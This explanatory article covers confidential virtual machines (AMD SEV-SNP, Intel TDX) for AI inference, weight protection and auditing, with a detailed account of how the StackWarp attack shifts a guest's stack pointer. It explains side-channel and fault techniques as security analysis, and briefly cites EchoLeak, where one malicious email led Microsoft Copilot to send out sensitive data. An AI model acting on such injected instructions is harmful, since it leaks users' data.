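# Microarchitectural attacks on confidential virtual machines, StackWarp among them, and how far to trust AI systems that run inside them

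## What a confidential virtual machine is and what it promises

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor protects the virtual machine's memory and registers (registers hold the few values a processor is working on at a given moment) from the company that runs the server. AMD builds this feature into its server processors under the name SEV-SNP and Intel under the name TDX, and cloud providers rent out machines that use it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* uses the industry's wider term, confidential computing, for protecting data while a program computes on it.

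AI services have a particular interest in confidential virtual machines because a language model on a remote server ordinarily processes every prompt in readable form, and its weights, the numbers produced by training, are in the same server's memory. WhatsApp's AI features run on SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs so that Meta, which owns WhatsApp and the servers, cannot read the messages those features summarise. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes that system from the auditors' perspective.

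Researchers have repeatedly broken protections of this kind since 2023. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, January 2026) showed that a malicious server operator can move the stack pointer inside an SEV-SNP machine. This register marks where a program's current return address and local data lie in memory, so an operator who moves it can change what the program does.

### An ordinary cloud server

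A physical server in a data centre usually runs work for several customers at once. Each customer gets a virtual machine, which has its own operating system and behaves as if it had the hardware to itself. A program called the hypervisor creates these machines and divides the hardware among them. The server with its hypervisor is called the host, and each virtual machine is called a guest.

*Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (Wilke, 2025) describes how the guest and the hypervisor take turns. The guest runs directly on the processor until the hypervisor must handle an event, such as a timer going off or the guest touching memory that the host has not yet supplied. The processor then leaves the guest, which is called an exit, stores the guest's registers in memory and starts the hypervisor. Afterwards it reloads the registers and the guest continues.

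The memory addresses that a guest's programs use are translated twice. The guest's operating system keeps page tables, which map these addresses to what the guest treats as physical memory, in blocks of 4,096 bytes called pages. The hypervisor keeps a second set, the nested page tables, which map each of those pages to its actual location in the server's memory chips.

On an ordinary server, the operator can access all of this. The hypervisor can read and write the guest's memory and the registers stored at each exit, so an administrator or an intruder who controls the hypervisor can copy prompts, take encryption keys or alter the running program. Encrypted disks and network connections do not prevent this, because the program must decrypt data before computing on it. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, compares the customer to a tenant who expects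 the landlord not to snoop. Providers support that expectation with background checks, access audits and separated networks. But Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, point out that these controls are administrative and leave the operator's technical access unchanged.

### Enclaves for programs and for whole machines

The processor's hardware shields an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), from access by any other software on the server, including the hypervisor.

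Intel's SGX, released in 2015, does this for individual programs. It suited small, self-contained jobs such as handling keys. Developers at first had to rewrite their software for it, and all the enclaves on an early SGX processor shared at most 256 MB of protected memory. Later versions allow up to 512 GB per processor socket, but an enclave still cannot run an operating system. A confidential virtual machine puts the boundary around the whole guest, so existing software can run in one with few changes. However, the user has to trust much more code, because the boundary also encloses the guest's operating system and any flaws in it.

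AMD and Intel put the trusted components in different places. AMD's chips contain a separate secure processor with its own firmware, which sets up each guest, creates its encryption keys and signs statements about it. Intel inserts a layer of its own software, the TDX module, between the hypervisor and the guests. The hypervisor must go through this module to enter a guest or to change the mapping of its private memory. This gives Intel a convenient place for extra checks, but it is also more code to get right. Version 1.5 of the module added 34,862 lines. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a review of that version by a Google team working with Intel, reports one flaw that let the host take over a guest completely and four that leaked the module's confidential memory. Intel has fixed all five.

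### The three protections of SEV-SNP

SEV-SNP uses three mechanisms that are meant to guarantee confidentiality (the host cannot learn the guest's data) and integrity (the host cannot change what the guest computes).

**Memory encryption.** The processor's memory controller encrypts the guest's private data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. Each guest has its own key, which the secure processor generates at random and passes to the controller over a link that the hypervisor cannot reach. A hypervisor that reads the guest's private memory therefore gets ciphertext. Data in the processor's registers and caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data) is unencrypted, because encrypting every cache access would be too slow.

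The controller mixes the physical address into the encryption, so the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. But the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, as AMD notes in its guidance for developers. An observer can therefore learn something about the data by watching whether its ciphertext changes or repeats, a method known as the ciphertext side channel. The guest exchanges data with devices and the hypervisor through pages it marks as shared, which this encryption doesn't cover. Anything sensitive sent through them needs separate encryption in software.

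Each time the guest exits to the hypervisor, the processor encrypts the guest's registers before saving them to memory, and it blocks the hypervisor from writing to that memory. AMD processors can also mask the values differently at every exit, so that an unchanged register doesn't produce the same ciphertext twice. The hypervisor still needs some register values, for instance when the guest asks which features the processor has. The guest copies only those values into a shared page, and it has to check the reply before relying on it.

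Encryption alone does not stop tampering. Without a key, a hypervisor could still restore an old copy of a page, fill a page with noise, or switch the page behind one of the guest's addresses. The **reverse map table (RMP)** has an entry for every 4 KB page of memory that records which guest owns the page, the guest address where it belongs, and whether the guest has accepted it. The processor checks this entry whenever the hypervisor writes to memory and whenever the guest reads or writes a private page.

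Suppose the guest has stored a secret at address A and the hypervisor tries to substitute other data. The hypervisor can assign a second page to A and change its own page tables to match. But assigning a page clears its "accepted" mark, which only the guest can set, so the guest's next access to A raises an exception. Since the guest has already accepted a page at A, it should treat the exception as interference by the hypervisor and shut down. If it accepted the new page instead, the hypervisor could switch between the two pages at will. The guarantee, according to AMD (2020), is that a guest that reads a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an exception.

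This guarantee covers pages in memory. While the guest is running, its registers are inside a processor core, where SEV-SNP depends on the core to execute instructions correctly. The RMP does not check reads by the hypervisor, because encryption is supposed to make them harmless. The host can therefore see ciphertext unless a newer option called ciphertext hiding is switched on. TDX blocks such reads as standard.

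AMD introduced SEV in 2016 to encrypt a guest's memory, but it left the guest's registers exposed to the hypervisor at every exit. SEV-ES, from 2017, encrypted the registers but did not stop the host from replaying, corrupting or remapping the guest's memory. AMD had designed both for a hypervisor that might have bugs but was not malicious. SEV-SNP was the first version designed to protect against a malicious hypervisor, and according to Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview*, it arrived in 2021 with the third generation of AMD's EPYC server processors.

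### Attestation

These protections help customers only if they can tell that the host turned them on and started the right software. Attestation lets customers check both, and the order of its steps matters.

The customer first gives the host the guest's initial software, which must contain no secrets because the host can read it. As the host loads the software, the secure processor computes a running hash (a short fingerprint) over every page, its address and the order of loading. Changing one byte, or loading two pages in a different order, gives a different result. The guest then starts, generates a new pair of encryption keys and requests an attestation report. The report contains the launch fingerprint, the platform's patch levels and up to 64 bytes chosen by the guest. These bytes are typically a hash of the guest's new public key together with a random number from the customer. The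 random number shows that the report is not an old one. The secure processor signs the report with a key that traces back to AMD. The customer checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the expected one, and only then sends secrets over a connection that ends inside the guest.

A valid report identifies the software but does not show that it is secure, because a program with a security hole or a deliberate back door gets as valid a signature as a sound one. The fingerprint describes the guest at launch, so a later break-in does not change it. Customers can pay someone else to check the report, but Swidowski and colleagues insist that the decision to trust the machine remains the customer's.

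### Architecture, microarchitecture and two kinds of attack

A processor's architecture specifies the instructions and registers available to software and the result each instruction must produce. The microarchitecture is the machinery a particular chip uses to implement that specification, including its caches, the circuits that predict which way a program will branch, and the units that work on several instructions at once. In principle, the microarchitecture affects only how fast a program runs. Some of the machinery runs on microcode, low-level code inside the processor that the manufacturer can update to patch many hardware flaws.

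Simultaneous multithreading (SMT), or hyperthreading, lets two threads run on one physical core at the same time. Each thread has its own registers, but the two share the core's caches, arithmetic units and some of its settings. On a server with SMT switched on, a confidential guest may share its core with another customer's virtual machine, or with a thread that the hypervisor has put there on purpose.

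A side channel is a way to infer secrets from effects such as timing, cache use or page accesses, without reading the data itself. The timing signal can be strong. According to Wilke, a value arrives in 3 to 5 clock cycles from the nearest cache, but takes roughly 200 to 500 from the memory chips. An attacker who shares a cache with a victim can fill part of it with their own data, wait, and then time how long that data takes to access. Slow accesses show where the victim's data has pushed the attacker's out, and so which addresses the victim has been using.

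A fault attack makes the processor compute something wrong at a moment the attacker chooses. The attacker can do this by lowering the processor's voltage or by using Rowhammer, in which a program accesses one spot in a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighboring cells. At first, side channels threaten confidentiality and fault attacks threaten integrity, but an attacker who can make a login check return the wrong answer will soon be able to read data as well.

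### What the host still controls

The host still has to run the server, and this leaves it with a good deal of power over a guest it cannot read.

- **Scheduling.** The host decides when each of the guest's virtual processors runs, on which core, and what runs beside it on the same core. It can also pause the guest for good, which is why neither AMD nor Intel promises availability.
- **Page mappings.** The host supplies the guest's memory and can temporarily withdraw access to any page. The RMP checks who owns a page and where it belongs, but not the access permissions in the host's own page tables. With TDX the hypervisor has to ask the TDX module, which still offers a function for blocking a page.
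- **Interrupts.** The host can interrupt the guest at any time. It can also inject interrupts into the guest, unless the guest uses one of the optional modes that restrict this.
- **Core settings.** The host sets the clock frequency and the division of cache and memory bandwidth, and it writes the model-specific registers, through which privileged software configures a core. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* acknowledges a report that a hypervisor can use the cache and bandwidth controls to spy on SEV-SNP guests.
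- **Performance counters.** These count events inside the core, such as completed instructions. On AMD processors before the Zen 5 generation the host can watch them while a guest runs.

Two techniques built from these powers recur in nearly all the attacks on confidential virtual machines. The first is the page-fault channel. The host withdraws access to a page. When the guest next touches that page, the processor raises a page fault and hands control to the host, revealing which page the guest accessed and when. The host then restores access, blocks other pages and lets the guest continue. On SEV-SNP, the fault also reveals whether the guest was reading, writing or executing, but not the exact position within the page. Repeating this process traces the program's memory accesses in steps of 4 KB. Wilke cites work by Xu and others that recovered text documents and the outlines of images from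 such traces.

Single-stepping gives the host much finer control, one instruction at a time. The host sets a timer to go off just after the guest resumes and slows the guest's next instruction so that the interrupt arrives before that instruction finishes. Processors act on interrupts only between instructions, so the guest completes exactly one and stops. The host can do this thousands of times in a row. It still sees no data, but it can count how many instructions the guest executes between one page and the next, and so tell which branch the program took. If cryptographic code takes a slightly longer path for some values of a key, the count reveals those values. Single-stepping also lets an attacker stop the guest right before a particular instruction, as a fault attack requires.

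Wilke and colleagues made single-stepping reliable on SEV-SNP and published the tools. They then did the same on TDX, despite its built-in defence. When the TDX module detects that the guest has run for a suspiciously short time, it runs a random number of further instructions before returning control. Slowing the core's clock, which the host still controls, was enough to make the short runs look normal. Intel has since changed the detection but left software developers to deal with a related leak, which reveals how many instructions the guest has executed. SEV had no countermeasure when Wilke finished writing in December 2024.

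AMD does not regard this as a broken promise. Its 2020 white paper lists page-level side channels among the threats that SEV-SNP does not mitigate. AMD's bulletin on *SNPeek*, a toolkit for measuring such leaks, classes everything the toolkit demonstrates as known and out of scope. The bulletin also points to ciphertext hiding and protected performance counters on Zen 5. AMD advises developers to write sensitive code so that its memory accesses and timing do not depend on secrets. This is reasonable for a cryptographic library, but Wilke considers it infeasible to write all software this way. A confidential virtual machine contains an entire operating system, and an AI service adds a GPU driver and an inference program.

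### The path of a prompt

The October 2026 version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes the system in enough detail to follow a single request from the phone to the GPU and back. The system is meant to keep out its own operator, Meta.

1. **Finding a server.** The phone connects through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address and makes it hard for Meta to steer a chosen user to a chosen machine. The protections of the confidential virtual machine do not come into play yet.
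2. **Checking the guest.** A load balancer picks a guest, which replies with a certificate containing its attestation report. The phone checks the signature chain up to AMD, the minimum patch level, and proof that the guest's software appears in a log kept by Cloudflare. If a check fails, the phone sends no prompt.
3. **In transit.** The phone encrypts the prompt with a key that only it and the guest hold. The relay, Meta's network and the host all carry ciphertext. Google Cloud offers its customers software for the same kind of attested connection.
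4. **Inside the guest.** The guest decrypts the prompt, and from here on SEV-SNP has to protect it: memory encryption when it goes out to the memory chips, encrypted registers at every exit, the RMP against tampering. In the core and its caches the prompt is in the clear. The page-fault channel and single-stepping apply at this stage. In Meta's design the first guest then passes the request to a second one that runs the model, over another attested connection.
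5. **To the GPU.** The guest's processor does more than forward text. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that it also cuts the prompt into the units the model works on, handles the weights and launches the GPU's programs, so a confidential GPU attached to an ordinary virtual machine would protect very little. The driver inside the guest encrypts what it sends across to the NVIDIA H100, after the guest has checked the GPU's own attestation. In the GPU's memory the data is unencrypted, and access locks and the chip's packaging have to protect it.
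6. **Back to the phone.** The answer returns to the guest over the encrypted link, and the guest encrypts it for the user's phone.

Meta deliberately left one gap in this protection for web searches. To get current information, the model can write a search query based on the prompt and the conversation. This query leaves the guest in plaintext and goes first to Meta's ordinary servers and then to a search provider, so part of what a user typed can reach Meta in readable form without any attack on the hardware. Meta does not attach the user's identity, limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, and lets users switch the feature off.

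## Deciding what an AI service needs protected, and from whom

Whether a confidential virtual machine suits an AI service depends on what the service has to keep safe and who might attack it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from a security company and an AI developer, distinguishes the owner of the model, the user who supplies the data, and the provider that runs the servers. For planning purposes, each should treat the other two as attackers. One company may fill two of these roles, as Meta does by supplying the model and running the servers behind WhatsApp's AI features.

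AI companies use enclaves to hide users' prompts from the operator, which is called private inference, and to protect model weights on rented servers. Researchers have also proposed that hardware owners use enclaves to prove which model ran on their hardware, or how they trained it, to an outsider such as an auditor, a regulator or the other party to a treaty.

### Private inference

In private inference, the assets are the prompt, the answer, and anything else the model reads on the user's behalf, such as earlier messages, retrieved documents and cached text. The user distrusts the operator, which could mean an employee with administrator rights, an intruder who has taken over the host, or the company as a whole. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise designers to assume that this attacker fully controls every machine, network and storage bucket outside the enclave.

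Meta and Google both discard the user's data when a session ends, so an attacker has to be in place while the guest is handling the request. Both also send requests through outside relays, which makes it hard for an insider to single out one person. But an insider who gets into one of Meta's guests may find several people's messages, since each guest serves multiple users.

In theory, users could avoid trusting the server's hardware by using homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that this can take up to 10,000 times the normal computing time. In the paper's tests, running Llama 2 models inside Intel's enclaves reduced throughput by less than 10% in most configurations, and using NVIDIA's confidential H100 GPUs reduced it by 4 to 8%. Because the difference is so large, a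 company that wants to offer private inference from a large model has little choice but to use enclaves, despite the attacks on them.

Even when a model runs in an enclave, the provider can read any request it decrypts before passing it to the enclave. Users therefore need to know where their encryption ends. They also need a way to check the software inside the guest, because that software could log their prompts. Publishing the source code is enough only if people can confirm that the running program matches it, for example by compiling the source themselves and getting an identical file.

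Meta's Private Processing runs on SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100. Meta plans for malicious or compromised insiders, compromised suppliers and hostile users, but leaves collusion with its hardware vendors out of scope. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed the system and found that its guarantees depend mainly on how robust the AMD and NVIDIA technologies are. Meta is too optimistic about SEV-SNP. It still names denial of service as the main attack left to a malicious hypervisor in the October 2026 version of its paper. Meta acknowledges in the same paper that AMD excludes side channels. StackWarp had also shown nine months earlier that a hypervisor could change what a guest does.

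Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service that Google built for its own AI features. The servers that receive and prepare requests run in SEV-SNP guests. The Gemini models run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, on what the company calls a hardened platform with properties "comparable to a typical TEE". Nobody can open a command line on these machines, even in an emergency.

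Google also checks its servers differently from Meta. The servers attest to one another, and Google compares the results with its own internal reference values. A server that passes receives a secret key, and the user's device connects only to servers that can prove they have one. Google publishes hashes of the server programs, and as of November 2025 it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence at a later date. This protects reasonably well against a rogue Google employee but much less against Google itself, which designs the TPU, makes the security chip that anchors the attestation, and decides which software passes. WhatsApp users at least get a signature from AMD that Meta cannot produce on its own.

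The AI developer Cohere sells businesses a service called Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the service runs inference in a confidential virtual machine, such as one using TDX or SEV-SNP, and uses Intel Trust Authority to check the attestation. Cohere describes Intel Trust Authority as independent, and it is independent of Cohere and the cloud operator, but on a TDX machine Intel also made the processor.

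A service has more to protect when it is an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with outside tools. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) adds the agent's long-term memory, its login credentials and the exact content of each tool call. Search engines, databases and other tools usually run outside the enclave, so some of this information has to leave it. Attackers can also steal data without attacking the hardware. In the EchoLeak exploit of 2025, a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. A confidential virtual machine would not have prevented that, because the attack came in as ordinary input.

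### Protecting weights on rented servers

A developer that rents servers wants to keep the model's weights and architecture secret from the cloud provider and from anyone who breaks into the provider's systems. If the developer installs the model on a customer's premises, it distrusts the customer instead.

An attacker who wants the model's weights has the same powers over the host as in private inference, and far more time. A prompt passes through once, but the weights stay in memory for as long as the model is in service, so an attacker who fails can try again. The attacker can also steal the encrypted weights from storage and keep them until someone finds a way to decrypt them.

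The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, too many to copy practically through a slow side channel. But the key that decrypts the stored weights is typically 32 bytes or less, and an attacker with the key and the encrypted file can decrypt the whole model. The key is therefore the first asset for a developer to worry about when judging a side channel.

Normally a key server holds this key and releases it only to a guest with the right attestation report. The guide warns against using the cloud provider's standard key service for this without further thought. Someone who takes over the developer's administrator account there can edit the access policy, request the key and decrypt the weights without attacking a guest. The provider could do the same.

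Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) sketches a design that protects both weights and prompts. Anthropic presented it as early research, with no commitment to a product. Most of the inference server stays outside the trusted part, so engineers can change it often without putting secrets at risk. A small program called the loader runs in a separate virtual machine, where it decrypts the weights and prompts, passes them to the AI chip and returns encrypted results. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code.

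This design relies on a trusted platform module, which records a hash of each stage as the machine starts up. A key server checks the final hash before it releases any keys. Anthropic also wanted encrypted memory that a malicious hypervisor could not read, but found that the methods for sharing such memory with AI chips were not yet well established. In the meantime, it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. This interim version protects the weights from an intruder in the rest of the inference server but not from the cloud provider, so an attack like StackWarp would give a malicious provider little that it couldn't already get.

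Some models need more protection than this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a scale of five security levels from the research institute RAND. The top two levels are meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable states, and RAND recommends them for models whose theft would be dangerous. At those levels, the enclave must include protection against physical attacks, the key that encrypts the weights must be created and kept inside the enclave, and the code must be audited and signed. SEV-SNP and TDX protect only partly against physical attacks, as their makers' threat models show.

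### Proving to an outsider what ran

Suppose a regulator has tested a model and wants to confirm that the developer is serving that same model. The developer doesn't want to hand over the weights or its customers' prompts. An enclave could satisfy both sides roughly as follows.

1. The developer and the regulator agree on a piece of recording software. Both inspect the source code and work out the fingerprint that the hardware should report for it.
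2. The developer starts a guest with this software, which computes a hash of the weights before it loads them.
3. The guest puts that hash and a random number from the regulator into its attestation report.
4. The regulator checks the signature and the software's fingerprint, and compares the hash with that of the model it tested. If they match, that model was loaded, and the regulator has not seen a single weight.

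To document training, the software would also hash the training data, the code and the finished weights, so that the record ties the final model to what went into it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* considers using enclaves for this kind of oversight. The cryptographic alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It can establish that a particular model produced an output, but it slows inference by several orders of magnitude. In related work, Forough and colleagues propose building audit documents from attestation evidence and records of where each result came from. Open problems they list include alignment with the EU's AI Act and attestation for a chain of agents running in different enclaves, where the auditor has to check every link.

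Here the service needs to protect a truthful record from the owner of the hardware, who is not trusted. This is much harder than protecting customers' data from a cloud operator that spies on them. The owner can take a server into a laboratory, open it, attach equipment to the memory and spend months attacking it. It can also choose the weakest processor model it is allowed to use and delay patches that would close a useful hole. It may need to succeed only once, because a signing key extracted from one chip lets the owner produce valid-looking reports for computations that never happened. According to Asad and colleagues, researchers have already extracted the secret behind such keys from first-generation SEV-SNP processors.

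Even with a perfect enclave, an attestation report shows only what ran in one guest, so a developer could train a second model on servers that produce no reports. The owner can also switch the guest off. This causes an outage for a WhatsApp user, but a developer under inspection could do it to avoid creating evidence. An agreement would have to treat missing reports as a violation and include some other way of counting the owner's chips.

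### What AMD and Intel promise

AMD and Intel each publish a threat model, which states the attacks a technology is meant to stop. An attack inside the threat model is a flaw for the company to fix, but customers may never get a patch for one outside it. AMD, for example, declined to release any mitigation for the method described in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, because the attacker needs physical access to the motherboard. StackWarp is inside the threat model, since SEV-SNP is supposed to stop a malicious hypervisor from tampering with a guest.

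The table summarises AMD's 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP and Intel's white paper on TDX, together with later statements from Intel.

| Threat | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious hypervisor reads or alters the guest's private memory or registers | Inside | Inside |
| Malicious boot firmware (BIOS) | Inside | Inside |
| Side channels through caches and memory accesses | Outside | Left to the guest's software |
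| Analysis of memory chips after power-off | Inside | Inside |
| Tampering with memory while the machine runs | Outside | Partly inside in the white paper; Intel later placed interposer attacks outside |
| Host refuses to run the guest | Outside | Outside |

Both companies distrust the host's software. AMD assumes that the hypervisor, the BIOS, the device drivers and other virtual machines are malicious and may be working together. It trusts only the chip, the secure processor and the guest. Intel also trusts the TDX module, the code that loads it, and a small enclave that signs the attestation reports.

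Some of AMD's protections are optional, including limits on the interrupts a host can inject, protection against a hypervisor that manipulates the guest's branch prediction, and trustworthy information about the processor's features. A customer can't tell from the name "SEV-SNP" on a product page whether the provider uses them.

Intel, like AMD, leaves defending against side channels to software developers. In 2026 researchers presented TDXRay, a tool that traces a TDX guest's memory accesses. Intel's response, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), refers developers to its guidance for writing resistant software. AMD's response, under the same title (2026), repeats the answer in its bulletin on SNPeek. Outside reviews may not cover side channels either. Google's security review of the TDX module excluded attacks that leak memory access patterns, despite the known risk.

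AMD's white paper justifies letting a host work out which program a guest is running by saying that the customer's data is usually more sensitive than the program's identity. That is sensible for a database but less reassuring for an AI service if its memory accesses depend on the words in the prompt, because the host then learns about the data as well.

TDX protects memory against only some physical attacks. It stores a 28-bit check value with each cache line, the small block in which a processor fetches memory. If someone corrupts the memory, the value no longer matches and the guest shuts down. But an attacker who records a block with its check value and later puts both back will pass the check, and Intel says TDX does not stop such replays.

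In its white paper, Intel claims some defence against capturing, moving and aliasing memory contents through the memory interface. Researchers later attacked Intel's enclaves with interposers, devices fitted between the processor and its memory, and Intel responded that such attacks are beyond what its memory encryption protects against. Intel (2025) took the same position on newer processors with DDR5 memory. Anyone choosing hardware should go by these later statements.

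This is awkward for private inference and rented weights. Asad and colleagues point out that the same company typically runs the hypervisor and houses the server. SEV-SNP customers therefore have to trust that company to protect the hardware while distrusting it as the hypervisor's operator. This arrangement can still be worthwhile, since a remote intruder has no physical access and a cloud provider can restrict which of its employees do. It no longer makes sense when the hardware's owner is the party under inspection, because the owner also controls physical security. Someone else would then have to provide that security, perhaps by keeping the servers at a site that both sides control.

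### Uses and attackers

The table below lists what each attacker could target. In the last column, readers can enter whether the attacker matters for their service and what would stop the attack: the chip, the operator's physical security, the service's software, or nothing. An answer of "the chip" should match an "inside" entry in the makers' threat models, and the host needs current patches. If nothing would stop the attack, the service needs another safeguard or should not handle the data at risk.

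| Attacker | Private inference | Weights on rented servers | Proof to an outsider | Your service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User or website that sends hostile input | Other users' prompts; data the agent can reach | Weights, if the guest's software has a hole | The record, if the recording software has a hole | |
| Another customer on the same server | Traces of prompts in shared caches | Traces of the decryption key | Minor, if the owner runs every machine | |
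| Administrator or intruder who controls the hypervisor | Prompts and answers; the main attacker | Weights and key; the main attacker | The record; works for the party under inspection | |
| Person with physical access to the running server | Prompts; the user relies on the operator's guards | Weights and key; the developer relies on the landlord's guards | Signing keys and the record; the main attacker | |
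| Author of the guest's software | Prompts, through hidden logging | None, if the developer wrote it | The record, unless the inspector has checked the code | |
| Chip maker or its suppliers | Everything | Everything | Everything; a serious problem between rival states | |
| Host that stops the guest | Outage | Outage | Missing evidence | |

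## How StackWarp moves the stack pointer inside a protected machine

StackWarp requires control of the hypervisor, but no physical access, foothold inside the guest or bug in the guest's software. The host changes one setting on a processor core at the right moment, and the stack pointer of the guest running on that core moves by a number of bytes the host chose.

### The stack and its pointer

When one function in a program calls another, the processor saves the place to return to on the stack, which also holds much of the functions' local data. CTF101's introductory tutorial *The Stack* explains that the stack is an ordinary area of memory, with no special hardware to hold its contents. The stack pointer, a register named rsp on 64-bit AMD and Intel processors, holds the address of the most recently stored item. The stack grows towards lower addresses, so storing an item lowers the pointer.

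Four instructions do most of the work. Push stores a value on the stack, and pop takes it off again. Call stores the address at which the program should later continue, known as the return address, and jumps to a function. Return takes that address off the stack and jumps to it. Each item occupies 8 bytes. Suppose the stack pointer starts at address 1000:

| Instruction | What the processor does | Stack pointer afterwards |
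|---|---|---|
| Push the number 7 | Writes 7 at address 992 | 992 |
| Call a function | Writes the return address at 984 and jumps to the function | 984 |
| Return | Reads the return address at 984 and jumps to it | 992 |
| Pop | Reads the 7 at 992 | 1000 |

An ordinary return instruction treats whatever 8 bytes the stack pointer points to as the return address, without checking them. If the pointer stood at 992 instead of 984 when the function returned, the processor would read the 7 and try to continue at address 7, and the program would crash. But if those 8 bytes happened to hold the return address of an earlier call, the program would continue in the wrong place without an error. Functions also locate many local variables by their distance from the stack pointer, so a shifted pointer can make a function read or overwrite the wrong data. An attacker can use such mistakes to get past a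 password check, for example.

SEV-SNP protects the stack in memory and the saved copy of the stack pointer, but it depends on the core to update the pointer correctly while the guest runs.

### The stack engine

The front end of a processor core fetches instructions and translates each one into one or more simpler steps, called micro-operations. Other units then carry out the micro-operations, several at a time. Finally, the core retires the instruction, which means it makes the instruction's results official. At any moment a core has many instructions in flight, meaning that it has translated them but not yet retired them.

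A push writes a value to memory and lowers the stack pointer by 8. Intel's processors before the Pentium M used an extra micro-operation to adjust the pointer in every stack instruction, according to O'Reilly's *Advanced Stack Management*. These adjustments kept the arithmetic units busy with trivial sums and made each push depend on the pointer produced by the previous one.

The Pentium M, which Intel introduced in 2003, had a small circuit in the front end, called the stack engine, to do this bookkeeping. The engine keeps a running offset, and the true stack pointer is the register's value plus that offset. If the register holds 1000 and the program pushes three values, the offset goes to −8, −16 and then −24. The core immediately has the addresses for those values, 992, 984 and 976, and can leave the register at 1000 for the time being.

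The core has to update the register when a program uses the stack pointer directly, for instance by subtracting 40 from it to make room for local variables. To do this, the core inserts a synchronising micro-operation that adds the offset to the register and resets the offset to zero. AMD's processors use similar techniques. The process is normally invisible to programs, but for short periods part of the stack pointer's value is outside the register.

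### How the shift happens

AMD's cores have a control bit that switches the stack engine on or off, which AMD has not documented. The bit sits in a model-specific register, so only privileged software such as the hypervisor can change it, and it applies to the whole core. With SMT switched on, two threads share that core, and the processor fails to synchronise the change properly between them. Zhang and colleagues describe the consequence as a freeze followed by a release:

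1. The stack engine is on, and one thread runs a few stack instructions. The front end translates them without any micro-operation to adjust the stack pointer, because the engine is keeping count.
2. Before these instructions retire, host software on the other thread switches the engine off for the whole core.
3. The instructions already in flight still write their values to memory. The stack pointer stays where it was, since the instructions leave the adjustment to an engine that is now off. The core holds back the offset.
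4. Host software switches the engine on again. The core applies the whole offset in one step to the stack pointer of whatever is now running on the thread where the stack instructions ran.

The effect on the stack pointer is

rsp′ = rsp ± Δ

where rsp is the pointer before the release, rsp′ is the pointer after it, and Δ is the offset that the core held back.

Stack instructions run by one program can shift the stack pointer of another. Suppose the host's code has its stack pointer at 1000 and pushes two 8-byte values. The values are written to memory at 992 and 984, and the pointer should now be 984. But the host has switched the engine off in the middle, so the pointer is still 1000 and Δ = 16. The host then lets the guest run on that thread. If the guest's stack pointer is 5000 when the host switches the engine back on, it becomes 4984, although the guest has pushed nothing. If the host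 had used two pops instead of two pushes, the guest's pointer would have moved up to 5016.

The host can check that its preparation worked before it affects the guest. If its own stack pointer has not moved after the two pushes, the core is holding back the full 16-byte change. If the pointer has moved, the host corrects it and tries again. The host therefore knows the size and direction of the shift in advance. Attackers who lower a processor's voltage have much less control, because they cannot simply choose which wrong result the processor produces.

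None of SEV-SNP's three main protections can detect the shifted stack pointer. The host never writes to the guest's memory, so the reverse map table has nothing to block. The host also doesn't touch the encrypted copy of the guest's registers, and at the next exit the processor encrypts and saves the shifted pointer as it would a correct one. An attestation report would be the same before and after the shift.

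Defending against earlier attacks on SEV-SNP's integrity does not stop StackWarp either. CacheWarp, found earlier by members of the same group, made the processor discard the guest's recent writes to memory, so the guest continued with old data. AMD has fixed that flaw. Heckler and WeSee injected interrupts that the guest's software mishandled. A guest can restrict which interrupts it accepts, but this does not help against StackWarp, which shifts the stack pointer without an interrupt that the guest could filter.

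AMD describes the flaw, CVE-2025-29943, as improper access control that lets an attacker with administrator privileges change the configuration of the processor's pipeline. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD* (2026) gives AMD's severity score as 4.6, or medium. That score is a poor guide for customers of confidential virtual machines. On most systems, a flaw that requires administrator privileges on the host is less urgent because anyone who has them already controls the system, but customers pay for SEV-SNP because it is supposed to protect them from such a person.

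### How the team found the control bit

Zhang and colleagues had no inside knowledge of AMD's design. They adapted a method that Kogler and others had published in 2022, in which a program flips the bits of a processor's model-specific registers one at a time and checks whether instructions behave differently. They split this work between the two threads of a core, flipping bits from the host on one and running the tests inside an SEV-SNP guest on the other. Any wrong result in the guest would mean that the host could change a protected computation from the other thread.

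The tests were short programs with known correct results. They covered every unprivileged instruction except those whose results vary by design, such as the one that generates random numbers. Some tests read and wrote data in each level of cache and in main memory. Others exercised branches, deeply nested function calls, code that rewrites itself, and direct changes to return addresses. The team ran them with whole registers set to zeros or ones, with single bits changed, and with bits flipping continuously while the guest ran.

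In its search on an AMD EPYC 9124, a Zen 4 server processor, the team found a single bit that repeatedly produced wrong results in the guest, with functions returning to the wrong places. The errors disappeared when the other thread was idle or when the guest's code avoided stack instructions, so the team began to suspect the stack engine. They reported the flaw to AMD in March 2025, and AMD had given its customers microcode patches by the time the team published it.

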